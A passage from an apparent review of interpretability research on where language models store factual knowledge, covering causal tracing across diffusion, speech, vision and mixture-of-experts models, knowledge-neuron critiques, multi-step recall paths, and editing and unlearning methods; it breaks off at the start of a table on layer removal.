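Sharma and colleagues suspected that the early site arises because models process text from left to right. Such a model can't identify the subject until the end of its name, and identifying it there is immediately useful. Masked diffusion models are a good test of this idea because every token can attend to the whole prompt. Park and Jo still found the early site in one such model, LLaDA-8B, so processing order can't be the whole explanation.

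Bidirectional attention may still affect what the model looks up. In LLaDA, the vector at "Space Needle" can reflect a relation that comes later in the prompt, which is impossible in a left-to-right model. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) argue in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that the first attention module makes use of this.

They corrupted prompts by replacing the subject with blanks, which appear throughout the model's training, and then restored states at the subject's tokens. They measured each effect as the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean probabilities that the restoration closed, so 1 means full recovery.

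Restoring ten layers at a time produced peaks at layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25, both mainly due to MLP modules. The second peak suggested a late site for recall at the subject's name, which would depart from the usual pattern. But with one layer restored at a time, no MLP module had an effect above about 0.03. Only the attention module in layer 0 stood out, at 0.238.

The late peak came from adding up small effects. Eight modules with effects of at most 0.03 can contribute about 0.24 between them, and restoring the MLP modules in layers 18 to 25 together recovered 0.207. The early peak doesn't reduce to a sum in this way. The MLP modules in layers 1 to 8 also had individual effects of at most 0.03, but together they recovered far more than 0.24:

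| Restored at the subject's tokens | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP module in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLP modules in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLP modules in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues restored the subject's states in layers 0 to 8, which recovered 0.946. The effect fell to 0.019 when they also held the states in layers 18 to 25 at their corrupted values. The recalled information evidently stays at the subject's tokens through these layers and moves to the blank the model has to fill only around layers 25 to 28. The late layers pass the information on rather than recalling it a second time.

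To find out what the first attention module contributes, the researchers limited which tokens the subject could attend to in layer 0. The module kept 84% of its effect (0.199 of 0.238) when the subject could attend only to the words of the relation, and 21% when it could attend only to other parts of the subject. They conclude that layer 0 merges the relation into the subject's vector, and that MLP modules 1 to 8 use this combination to look up the fact.

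The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. The table can't show that the MLP modules depend on the merged vector, because their restored outputs come from the clean run, where attention had already produced that vector. The 84% is also odd, because the relation's words are visible in the corrupted run too, and their value vectors in layer 0 are the same in both runs. If the subject attends only to those words, anything the restored output adds about the subject must come from how much attention each word receives. Inserting the attention output from a different subject with the same relation would show whether these attention weights carry information about the particular fact or only indicate that some subject is present.

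The process also worked in reverse. When Guo and colleagues left the attribute visible and blanked out the subject, the early effects appeared at the attribute's tokens, at about 0.45 for layer-0 attention and about 0.9 for early MLP modules. A left-to-right model can't do this with the same sentence if the subject comes first, because it can't use later tokens to predict earlier ones.

Dream-7B, a second diffusion model, gave similar results, with an attention effect of about 0.25 at the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 5. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so it may have inherited its strong early attention effect, although Guo and colleagues treat it as an independently trained model. LLaDA is better evidence, but the two diffusion studies differ somewhat on it. Park and Jo reported a secondary early attention effect in Dream and Qwen, but not in LLaDA. The results may differ because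 Park and Jo used noise instead of blanks.

### Speech and images

If a language model's MLP modules hold its facts, the model should use the same modules to answer a spoken question as a written one. The evidence for this is mixed.

In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, which turns speech into discrete tokens and processes them with a version of Llama 2 trained further on speech and text. Its traces for written prompts were nearly identical to those of the original Llama 2. When the prompts were spoken, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, although some remained around the subject.

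The model may use its text knowledge less effectively when it receives speech, or the names may be harder to recognize. Modica and colleagues checked their synthetic recordings with a small speech recognizer and found a word error rate of 19%. They attribute the errors partly to proper nouns, which are the words causal tracing depends on.

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, applied causal tracing to Qwen2-Audio-7B, in which a separate audio encoder processes the sound before the language model receives it. They added noise to the part of the recording that contains the subject, then restored states in the encoder and the language model. Among MLP modules, those in the middle layers of the language model had the largest effect, which matches the results for text. But among full states, layers 25 to 31 of the audio encoder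 had especially large effects, and the first word of the subject mattered more than the last.

Chung and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the language model jointly encode facts, but their tracing results could also occur if the encoder contained no facts. The encoder comes before the language model, so restoring a clean state near the encoder's end gives the language model a recognizable name, which can be enough to bring back the answer. Severing could help to distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't report such a test.

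It does report that editing one layer of the encoder gave an average score of 71.4 on the three usual tests (the edited prompt, paraphrases and neighboring facts), compared with 64.1 for editing one layer of the language model and 77.6 for editing both. An edit to the encoder might work by changing the representation of the subject's name that the language model receives, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact is stored in the encoder either.

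*Too Late to Recall* compared models more directly, by either naming a subject in the prompt or showing a picture of it. It found that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same early and late sites in both cases, but three LLaVA models didn't. The language models inside the LLaVA models used early MLP modules to recall facts about a named subject, but the combined models failed to use those modules for a pictured one. So a model can have the early site but not use it if the input doesn't reach it in a suitable form.

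### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP module in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token and adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores:

m = g₁ · E₁(x) + … + g_k · E_k(x)

A mixture-of-experts model can hold many more weights than it uses on any one token. This also makes it harder to locate a fact in a particular MLP, because the fact might depend on one expert, a particular combination of experts or the router's choice. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* that most editing methods still target ordinary MLP modules.

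The available attribution studies point to late layers. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three mixture-of-experts models with three ordinary ones. The contribution of the MLP modules or experts peaked 83% to 85% of the way through the mixture-of-experts models and 78% to 90% of the way through the others. But the study used Yu and Ananiadou's score, which favors late neurons in ordinary models as well, so the agreement between the two groups doesn't show whether either has an early site.

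The peaks that Li and colleagues report give little support to their interpretation that mixture-of-experts models concentrate their knowledge earlier. Mixtral peaks at 83.3% and its ordinary counterpart, Mistral, at 83.2%, and the earliest peak is in Llama-7B, which is also an ordinary model.

Their experiments with individual experts are more informative. Qwen1.5-MoE has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts the router selects. The right answer was among the model's top ten for 3% of the prompts with only the shared expert, and for none with only the router's first choice. With both, the figure was 82%, close to the full model's 85%.

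Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether recall depends on a single expert. They garbled the subject's name, restored the experts' combined output one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the right answer's score relative to a wrong answer's. On an initial set of 128 facts, restoring the output had the largest effect at layer 44 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and layer 19 of 32 in Mixtral. They then tested those layers on 128 other facts.

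In the Qwen model, one of the 128 experts in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the layer's average effect. Inserting that expert's output from a different fact did not help, so its contribution was specific to the fact. In Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer, no single expert stood out, but the pair the router had chosen did better than other pairs. Lu and colleagues suggest that dividing layers more finely into experts may allow more specialized roles, though the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test that.

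Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last position, so their experiment couldn't have found a site at the subject's name. At the last position, ordinary models also have their strongest effects in upper layers. The Qwen result at layer 44, 92% of the way through the model, therefore isn't clear evidence of an exception to the early pattern.

Some evidence suggests that mixture-of-experts models spread facts more widely than dense models do. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the 16-layer OLMoE with the dense 32-layer OLMo-7B. Masking the ten most important attention heads lowered the share of right answers among the top ten predictions by less than 10% in OLMoE and by about 50% in OLMo. Ten heads are 3.9% of all heads in OLMoE and 1% in OLMo, so OLMoE's smaller drop isn't due to masking a smaller share of its heads. Masking the top 1% of MLP neurons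 lowered the share of right answers by about 35% in OLMoE and 96% in OLMo. However, the models also differ in training data and training length, and the masking experiments don't separate effects at the subject's name from effects at the last position.

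## Does a measured peak show where a fact is stored?

Causal tracing, knockout and attribution scores all measure what happens while a model runs. Inferring from them where the weights store a fact takes a further step, which researchers have challenged on several grounds. Edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little effect. The method that finds neurons for facts also finds neurons for grammar. Some supposed knowledge neurons recur across unrelated facts, and a model can often recall the same fact through more than one set of layers.

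### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success near the tracing peak as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored, but they compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared tracing and editing results for each fact separately. If a trace shows where a particular fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its own trace is strong.

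The researchers used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token as a share of the total effect. They then edited the fact with ROME, separately in each of nine layers, and scored how far each edit raised the probability of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (P(after edit) − P(before edit)) / (1 − P(before edit))

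An edit that raises the probability of the new answer from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9. They then tried to predict the scores from the edited layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that each prediction explained, for this experiment and three variants.

| Editing task and score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
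| ROME inserts a false answer, edited prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| ROME inserts a false answer, paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| ROME erases the true answer, edited prompt | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning five layers forces the true answer despite a garbled subject | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

In the main experiment, the tracing result explained 0.1% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. In layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, a stronger trace was associated with slightly worse editing (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

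The result in the first row is less striking than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the variation comes from failed edits in that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. The choice of layer explains only 28% of the variation in paraphrase scores, which leaves much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still adds just 2.4 points.

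The task in the last row was the strongest attempt to find a connection, because it nearly matches causal tracing. The edit has to produce the right answer while noise garbles the subject. Even so, tracing added only 3.2 points, the largest gain for rewrite scores in any combination of five editing tasks and four methods. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, with zeroing instead of restoration, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

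The peak for a single fact depends on how many layers are restored at a time. As the researchers restored fewer, the peaks moved toward the first and last layers. With a window of ten layers, the value plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the value at layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, so layer 5 has an advantage unrelated to the fact.

The best reply to this objection is that an edit can override an association without changing the modules that store it. In the Quill Bridge example, the modules in layers 10 and 14 supply "Oslo", and the log-odds z are 6. If an edit makes the module in layer 12 subtract 12 from z, the probability of "Oslo" falls from 0.998 to 0.002. Layer 12 contributed nothing before the edit, so a tracing result showing no effect there would have been correct. The researchers suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact,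 and it happens that some do." They also credit tracing with identifying the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

This reply defends tracing, but it also implies that a successful edit can't confirm where a fact is stored, since an edit can succeed where the fact isn't stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make the same point with an example in which the evidence from editing looked strong. They adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. The best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. ROME's near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that the edited module held the original fact.

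### The same method finds grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tests whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues' method selects are specific to facts. The paper applies the method to sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", with the determiner blanked out so that BERT has to choose between "those" and "that". The search covered 283 determiner-noun pairs, with 1,000 sentences for each.

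The method identified one neuron in layer 9 (counting from 0) for every pair with "these" or "those" and for no pair with "this" or "that". A neuron in layer 10 showed the reverse pattern for most of the singular pairs. Both neurons are in BERT's top layers, where the method also finds neurons for facts.

Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "two" and "several" that hadn't been part of the search. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word is correct with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but usually comes before a plural. The researchers conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The neuron also had limited control over which determiner BERT preferred. After the edit, BERT still preferred the correct one in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%, and this was the largest drop in four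 such tests.

The same study put ROME through two tests stricter than paraphrasing, one for symmetry and one for synonyms. In the symmetry test, an edit made Rome the capital of Canada. GPT-2 XL then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada. In the synonym test, an edit sent people with a toothache to a lawyer, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, at least 96% of edits worked on the edited prompt, but the symmetry and synonym scores were much lower. The researchers argue that MLP modules store "token expression patterns" and that these fall short of knowledge.

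The grammar result is weak evidence against early storage. The search covered only the blank, where BERT chooses a word, so it would naturally find neurons that help choose between singular and plural.

The ROME failures arise partly because the method changes a module's output only for inputs whose key resembles the edited one, and the key at "tooth pain" may be quite different from the key at "toothache". The symmetry failure was expected, since Meng and colleagues had already found that each direction needs its own edit. A memory made of one-way associations, each tied to certain wordings, would fail both tests and still be a memory. The objection is stronger against calling its contents "knowledge", because someone who accepted that Canada had moved its capital would stop calling Ottawa the capital, while the edited model continued to do so.

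### Neurons that recur across unrelated facts

A more basic problem with the method of Dai and colleagues is that, in the last MLP module of GPT-2 Small, it often selects the same neurons for different facts. *Darkness Visible* applied it to 20 prompts with answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", and the same eight neurons were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If the top neurons stored these facts, they should have differed from prompt to prompt.

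On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons belong to a group of 27 that the study had already identified from their firing patterns, compared with 0.18 for a random choice. The study acknowledges that this comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because any method that looks for influential neurons will favor influential ones. But *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* provides independent support. Its list of neurons for choosing "himself" over "herself" in the same model includes numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer, which are all among the five most tightly linked members of the group of 27.

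These five neurons push the prediction toward common words such as "the" and "and". On a prompt about where astronauts landed in 1969, the model already favors "moon" before the last MLP module acts. The five neurons shift the prediction toward "the", and the rest of the module shifts it back. This may explain why zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and clearly fell for only one.

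The result is odd because an integrated gradient computed for one neuron alone equals the probability lost when that neuron is zeroed, so zeroing a neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability. The result would make sense if the neurons were ranked by the absolute value of their scores, or if they affect one another's contributions.

The study also tested whether the module supplies facts by itself. For 160 factual prompts, it added up the contributions of the neurons outside the group of 27. The right answer ranked in the top ten for only 18 prompts. Most of these were phrases with few sensible endings, such as "300,000 km per", which ends in "second". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

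These findings come from one late layer of a small model. A survey of the other 11 layers found no comparable group of neurons, and the study accepts that MLP modules in the middle layers promote the right attributes. Its suggestion that ROME also changes "routing decisions" instead of stored facts goes well beyond the evidence, because ROME edits a much earlier module. The result also may not apply to BERT, where Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons. Still, the study shows that a neuron with no particular connection to a fact can receive a high attribution score for it.

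### Early neurons tied to one subject

The early layers contain neurons that are much more specific. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing, whatever the prompt asks about it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They measured activations in standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, then scored each neuron:

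stability = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

A neuron with a mean of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, and 20 if it is 5. For 99% of the 200 subjects, the highest-scoring neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the 28-layer model. Different forms of a name, including most misspellings of "Barack Obama" and the name of Paris in several languages, usually led to the same neuron. This is evidence against the view that early MLP modules react only to particular strings of tokens.

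The researchers then multiplied each subject's neuron by negative numbers, down to −3. When they did this to Obama's neuron, a normalized measure of how well the model recalled facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was specific to the subject for 131 of the 200 neurons. Multiplying by −3 is harsher than knockout, though, because it pushes the stream away from the subject instead of only removing the neuron's contribution.

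In the reverse test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at "X" to an average over many subjects, and activated one subject's neuron there. They used 109 questions for which the model's top five predictions included the right answer when the name was present. Activating the correct subject's neuron brought the answer back into the top five for 63.3% of the questions. Activating another subject's neuron, or no neuron, did so for 1.8%. The 63.3% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each subject.

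The effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families. Some neurons in Qwen seem to respond to words more than identities. For example, "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" have the same top neuron, which passed the suppression test only for Troy.

An MLP neuron adds the same vector, scaled up or down, wherever it is active. That vector could contain several of Obama's attributes at once, but Yona and colleagues interpret the neurons as access points to facts that are spread more widely through the model. On this interpretation, removing an early MLP neuron would stop the model from retrieving the facts, even if other weights store them. A peak in the first few layers could therefore show where the model accesses facts rather than where it stores them.

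### More than one route to the same fact

Tracing and knockout test restored or missing pieces, but they don't show which sequence of layers is enough to get from a name to an attribute. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for such sequences in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts per model. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the search goes as follows:

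1. Take the vectors at Merkel's name after some layer and copy them into all higher layers, so that the name receives no further processing. The rest of the prompt runs as usual. The lowest layer at which the model still answers "German" sets the upper limit for the path. Here it is layer 9.
2. Run the same prompt with a similar subject whose name has the same number of tokens, such as Bill Gates, and record the vectors at the name. The answer for Gates is "English".
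3. Feed the embeddings of Merkel's name directly into a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with Gates's vectors. A jump to layer 5 produces "English", so it skips too much. Layer 4 is the highest layer that still leads to "German".
4. Take the output of layer 4 and again jump as far as possible, here to layer 8. Continue until the name needs no more processing.
5. To look for an alternative path, repeat the search without the upper limit from the first step.

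| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average length of the alternative path, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

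The main paths end early, 14% of the way through LLaMA and 22% of the way through Qwen. Nearly all of them need several layers, which is strong evidence against the idea that one layer holds a fact. The evidence that recall skips layers is stronger for Qwen, whose main paths skip two layers on average. LLaMA's skip 0.7 on average, and two-thirds of them skip none, so they run almost unbroken through the first layers.

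The subject's vectors may not contain the attribute, even though they need no more processing. The first step freezes the vectors at the name, but modules at later positions keep working and could supply "German" from a vector that only identifies Merkel.

The last vector on the path often isn't enough for a correct answer either. Hochman and colleagues inserted that vector into all higher layers while the layers below held vectors for another subject. LLaMA then gave a wrong answer for 44.5% of the facts, and Qwen for 56.1%. Later tokens must therefore also read from the name at earlier points on the path. In about 15% of paths, they must do so as early as layer 0, where the researchers hadn't expected to find the attribute.

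The alternative paths are harder to interpret, because the search tests only whether the right answer stays in first place. If the search were applied to the Quill Bridge, freezing the name after layer 10 would leave z = 2, which is enough for "Oslo" to win, so the main path would end there. Without the upper limit, the search would jump as far as it can, to layer 14, which is also enough on its own. It would then report a main path and an alternative, although the model uses both modules together in a normal run. An alternative path can therefore be either a backup that works only after a disruption, as in self-repair, or the other half of the usual computation.

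The depth of the alternatives also depends on how the search fills the skipped layers. Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without the vectors for Gates, instead passing the latest vector on the path through the skipped layers. The average lengths hardly changed, at 5.9 and 7.9 for the main paths and 9.0 and 10.7 for the alternatives. But the alternatives now ended on average at layer 17.7 in LLaMA and layer 20.9 in Qwen, about three to four layers later than before. Hochman and colleagues suspect that the conflicting information about Gates had forced the models to compute the attribute sooner. The main paths ended at almost the same layer as before, as expected, because the first step sets their limit in both versions.

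Hochman and colleagues note that their search may have missed many paths, because it takes the longest possible jump at each step instead of testing every combination of layers. For about a third of the facts, they could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer. They also don't know whether the models use the deeper layers this way in an undisturbed run, or whether those paths are leftovers from training.

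If recall normally takes several steps, that may also explain why tracing fails to predict editing success. An edit could succeed because it changes a step that recall has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. The tracing peak may still mark the usual route to a fact, but it can't show that this is the only route.

### What an MLP module can store in principle

None of these results suggests that MLP modules are bad at storing facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, wrote down the weights of a fact-storing module directly, without training it. The module has the gated form of current models, but without the Swish function:

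m = B · ((A · x) ⊙ (G · x))

The matrices A and G contain random numbers. The facts enter only through B, which is a sum with one term per fact. For an input x, the output is approximately

m ≈ (k₁·x)² v₁ + (k₂·x)² v₂ + … + (k_F·x)² v_F

where kᵢ is the vector for the i-th subject and vᵢ the vector for its attribute. The squares keep the facts apart. If x has a product of 1 with its own key and 0.1 with 50 others, the others have a combined weight of 50 × 0.1 = 5 without squaring, which could drown out the right answer. With squaring, their combined weight is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

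A module of this kind can store F facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F, provided that the vectors for subjects and attributes point evenly in all directions. No method with a fixed number of bits per weight can make the number of weights grow more slowly than this. For example, picking one of 1,000 possible answers takes about 10 bits, so 1,000 such facts need about 10,000 bits. The module needs more weights when the vectors cluster together, as they do in real language models. The best module built without gradient descent needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained module to store the same number of facts.

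In a transformer, the module also has to work with imprecise input, because attention never reproduces the subject's vector perfectly. Garcia and colleagues tested this by placing the subject among irrelevant tokens. Some modules that stored every fact correctly in isolation gave wrong answers, because the right attribute had outscored the others by too small a margin.

Researchers took a one-layer transformer trained on invented books and authors and replaced its MLP module with one that stored the same facts, but with 10% of them changed. They left the rest of the model unchanged. The new module scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines success on the edited facts, success on paraphrases and preservation of other facts. This is much more direct evidence of where the facts were stored than a tracing peak, because replacing the module changed the facts the model recalled.

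Ravfogel and colleagues found the opposite in another one-layer transformer, where the embeddings held the facts and the same MLP module worked with a new set of facts. The architecture therefore allows both arrangements, so a proof that MLP modules can store facts efficiently doesn't show where a pretrained model stores them. Garcia and colleagues analyze only constructed modules in a single layer, so their analysis gives no reason to expect facts in early layers rather than late ones.

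Their work also weakens two common arguments about trained models. They prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP module can be rewritten as a memory of its own inputs and outputs. This applies to modules that handle grammar as well as those that recall capitals, so the key-value formula can't be evidence that a module stores facts. They also use random matrices that spread every fact over all the neurons of the constructed module. If trained modules are similar, failing to find a neuron for a fact is only weak evidence that the module doesn't hold it.

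A more direct test for larger models would be to train two copies of the same model on different facts about the same invented people, then swap only their early MLP modules. If each model then gave the answers the other had been trained on, the swapped modules would have to contain the weights that distinguish the two sets of facts. If not, the associations might be stored elsewhere, or the swapped modules might no longer work with the layers around them.

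### What "stored in early MLPs" can still mean

Even if a location is proven to store a fact, queries about that fact might not all read from it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this by asking for the same fact in several formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask to find a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads that the model needs for that combination but not for others.

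In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model tested on countries' official languages, zeroing one of these sets of components lowered accuracy on the matching format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. When the researchers hid the country's name and restored only the selected components, the model regained most of its accuracy. Some of this separation comes from the search, which penalized effects on other formats, so it picked the most separable components and could leave out shared ones. But the search couldn't have found such sets if every format had depended on exactly the same components.

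The researchers also followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through training. If a fact were held in a single store, a model that could recall it in one format should soon be able to recall it in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the model couldn't do this by the expected point. This is probably partly because some formats are easier. Facts that the model first got right in multiple-choice questions, where it only has to recognize the answer, carried over much less often than facts it could already produce unaided.

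Elhelo and colleagues argue that these components are not interchangeable copies, because removing the set for one format impairs the model's answers in that format while the other formats still work. Writing out the reasoning first recovers some of the lost accuracy. In a test on landmarks with Gemma-2-9B, the removals reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first.

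So "stored in early MLPs" can mean that the weights of several MLP modules, mostly in the first half of the model, contain information about particular subjects that the model normally uses to answer simple questions about them. The severing and knockout experiments support this for groups of modules, and the neurons for individual subjects support it most directly in Qwen2.5-7B. The phrase can't mean that each fact is stored in a single neuron, module or layer.

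The content of that information is less certain. Some early weights may link "Space Needle" directly to "Seattle", while others may only identify the tower so that later modules can supply the city. Both would produce an early peak, but they matter differently for removing the fact. In the first case, changing the early weights could erase one copy of the association. In the second, it would only block the model's usual route to the association, and the model might still produce "Seattle" if the prompt had another format or if it wrote out a few steps of reasoning.

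## What can be done with the layer pattern?

If MLP modules in the early to middle layers do most of the recall, training them on an unrelated task should make a model forget more than training other modules would. Editing and deleting knowledge should also work best in these modules, and a memory added to the model should be most useful near them. Researchers have tested all of these predictions, and the results mostly fit the pattern, but few of the experiments could distinguish it from simpler explanations.

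### Fine-tuning around the culture neurons

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower task, often weakens the model's other abilities. Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether the choice of modules to train can prevent this. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B either on QNLI, which consists of question-and-sentence pairs, or on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In each run they updated only about 10% of the parameters.

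One version trained the modules with the most culture-general neurons, as identified by CULNIG's gradient scores. These were the seven MLP modules in layers 7 and 9 to 14. The other version trained modules with no such neurons, mostly attention modules in layers 0, 2 and 8 and from layer 27 upward, and the MLP modules in layers 41 and 43.

The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update:

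| Learning rate | Cultural scores after training modules with many culture neurons | Cultural scores after training modules with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Hardly change | Hardly change |
| 0.00003 | Fall | Hardly change |
| 0.00005 | Fall early in training | Fall as training continues |

At the middle rate, both versions improved on the task they trained for, so the second version gained the new skill with almost no cultural loss. At the highest rate, the first version failed to improve on QNLI. That rate was probably too high for the modules being trained, so part of the cultural loss in that run may be general damage.

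The neuron counts correctly predicted which version would forget more, but the two versions also differ in depth and in the type of module. A change to the MLP module in layer 10 alters the input of 37 later layers, while a change in layer 47 affects only the output. Training early MLP modules might therefore be risky regardless of what they contain. The experiment also tracked only QNLI, MRPC and the two cultural benchmarks, so it can't show whether the model lost cultural knowledge in particular or knowledge of every kind.

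A stricter test would train the same seven MLP modules twice, once with their culture-general neurons frozen and once with an equal number of other neurons frozen. Yamamoto and colleagues similarly suggest adding cultural knowledge by training the neurons in these modules that aren't culture-general, so that the model learns new facts and keeps the old ones. They leave this for future work.

### Editing several layers at once

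ROME writes a fact into a single MLP matrix, and its edits interfere with one another when there are many. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, instead spreads each change over a range of layers. It edits the layers where causal tracing shows that severing the MLP modules has the largest effect. In the 28-layer GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8.

MEMIT first computes how the vector at the last subject token would have to change after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then works upward from layer 3, and each layer supplies a share of the change that is still missing:

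share of layer l = remaining change / (8 − l + 1)

Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remaining five-sixths, and so on. If the layers respond as planned, each contributes the same amount.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, use similar ranges, such as layers 4 to 8 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B. Their contribution is a way to protect other knowledge. Let K₀ hold the keys of facts that should stay the same. AlphaEdit multiplies each weight change Δ by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, so that

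(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

For example, if all the protected keys point along (1, 0), P erases the first coordinate and keeps the second. AlphaEdit can then still edit a subject with the key (3, 4) through the second coordinate, but it can't edit a subject with the key (1, 0). Real keys point in too many directions for an exact solution, so AlphaEdit limits its changes to directions in which keys from ordinary text have only small components.

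Both methods choose one range of layers for a whole model rather than one for each fact. This is sensible, since a fact's own trace is almost no help in predicting where an edit to it will succeed. Tracing still gives these editors a workable default range. Yamamoto and colleagues propose updating cultural knowledge by applying the same editors to the MLP modules with the most culture-general neurons, but they haven't tried it yet.

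### Removing knowledge so that it stays removed

Unlearning is meant to delete knowledge from a model, such as private or dangerous information. A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the information, so researchers often retrain the model briefly to see whether the answer returns. If it returns quickly, the unlearning probably blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it.

The layer pattern suggests which modules to change to make an edit harder to undo. Suppose a model recalls an athlete's sport in early MLP modules, and a later attention head carries "basketball" to the last position. Changing the head would stop the model from giving that answer but leave the association in the MLP modules, so an edit to those modules should last longer.

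Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Unlearning* by comparing ways of choosing which components to train during unlearning. Some methods chose components by their effect on the output, and another chose the MLP modules involved in looking up the fact. On facts about athletes and on CounterFact, a collection of facts widely used to test editing, changes to the lookup modules carried over better to other question formats, made the facts harder to relearn and had fewer side effects.

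This result supports the pattern more directly than the other practical results do, because the competing selections were also attempts to localize the facts. It also suggests that a component's effect on the output is a poor guide to whether to delete it, since the components that deliver an answer also have a large effect.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) is less encouraging. In controlled experiments on methods that restrict unlearning to selected parameters, it found no fixed set of parameters that must change for unlearning to work. Both results can be true. Changing any of several regions may make a model forget a fact while keeping the rest of its knowledge, even if changes to some regions are easier to reverse.

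Resistance to relearning isn't proof that a fact was deleted either. Elhelo and colleagues found that the components a model uses to recall a fact can differ between question formats. An unlearning method that targets the lookup for one format therefore needs testing on the others, and also with the model writing out its reasoning.

### Removing layers

Engineers remove layers to make models smaller and faster, and the resulting drops in performance also roughly indicate what each layer contributes. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these drops across tasks. The tasks include choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag), finding the value that belongs to a given key (key-value retrieval), and solving math problems (MathQA and GSM8K).

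| Task | Model | How the model answers | Layers with large losses | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
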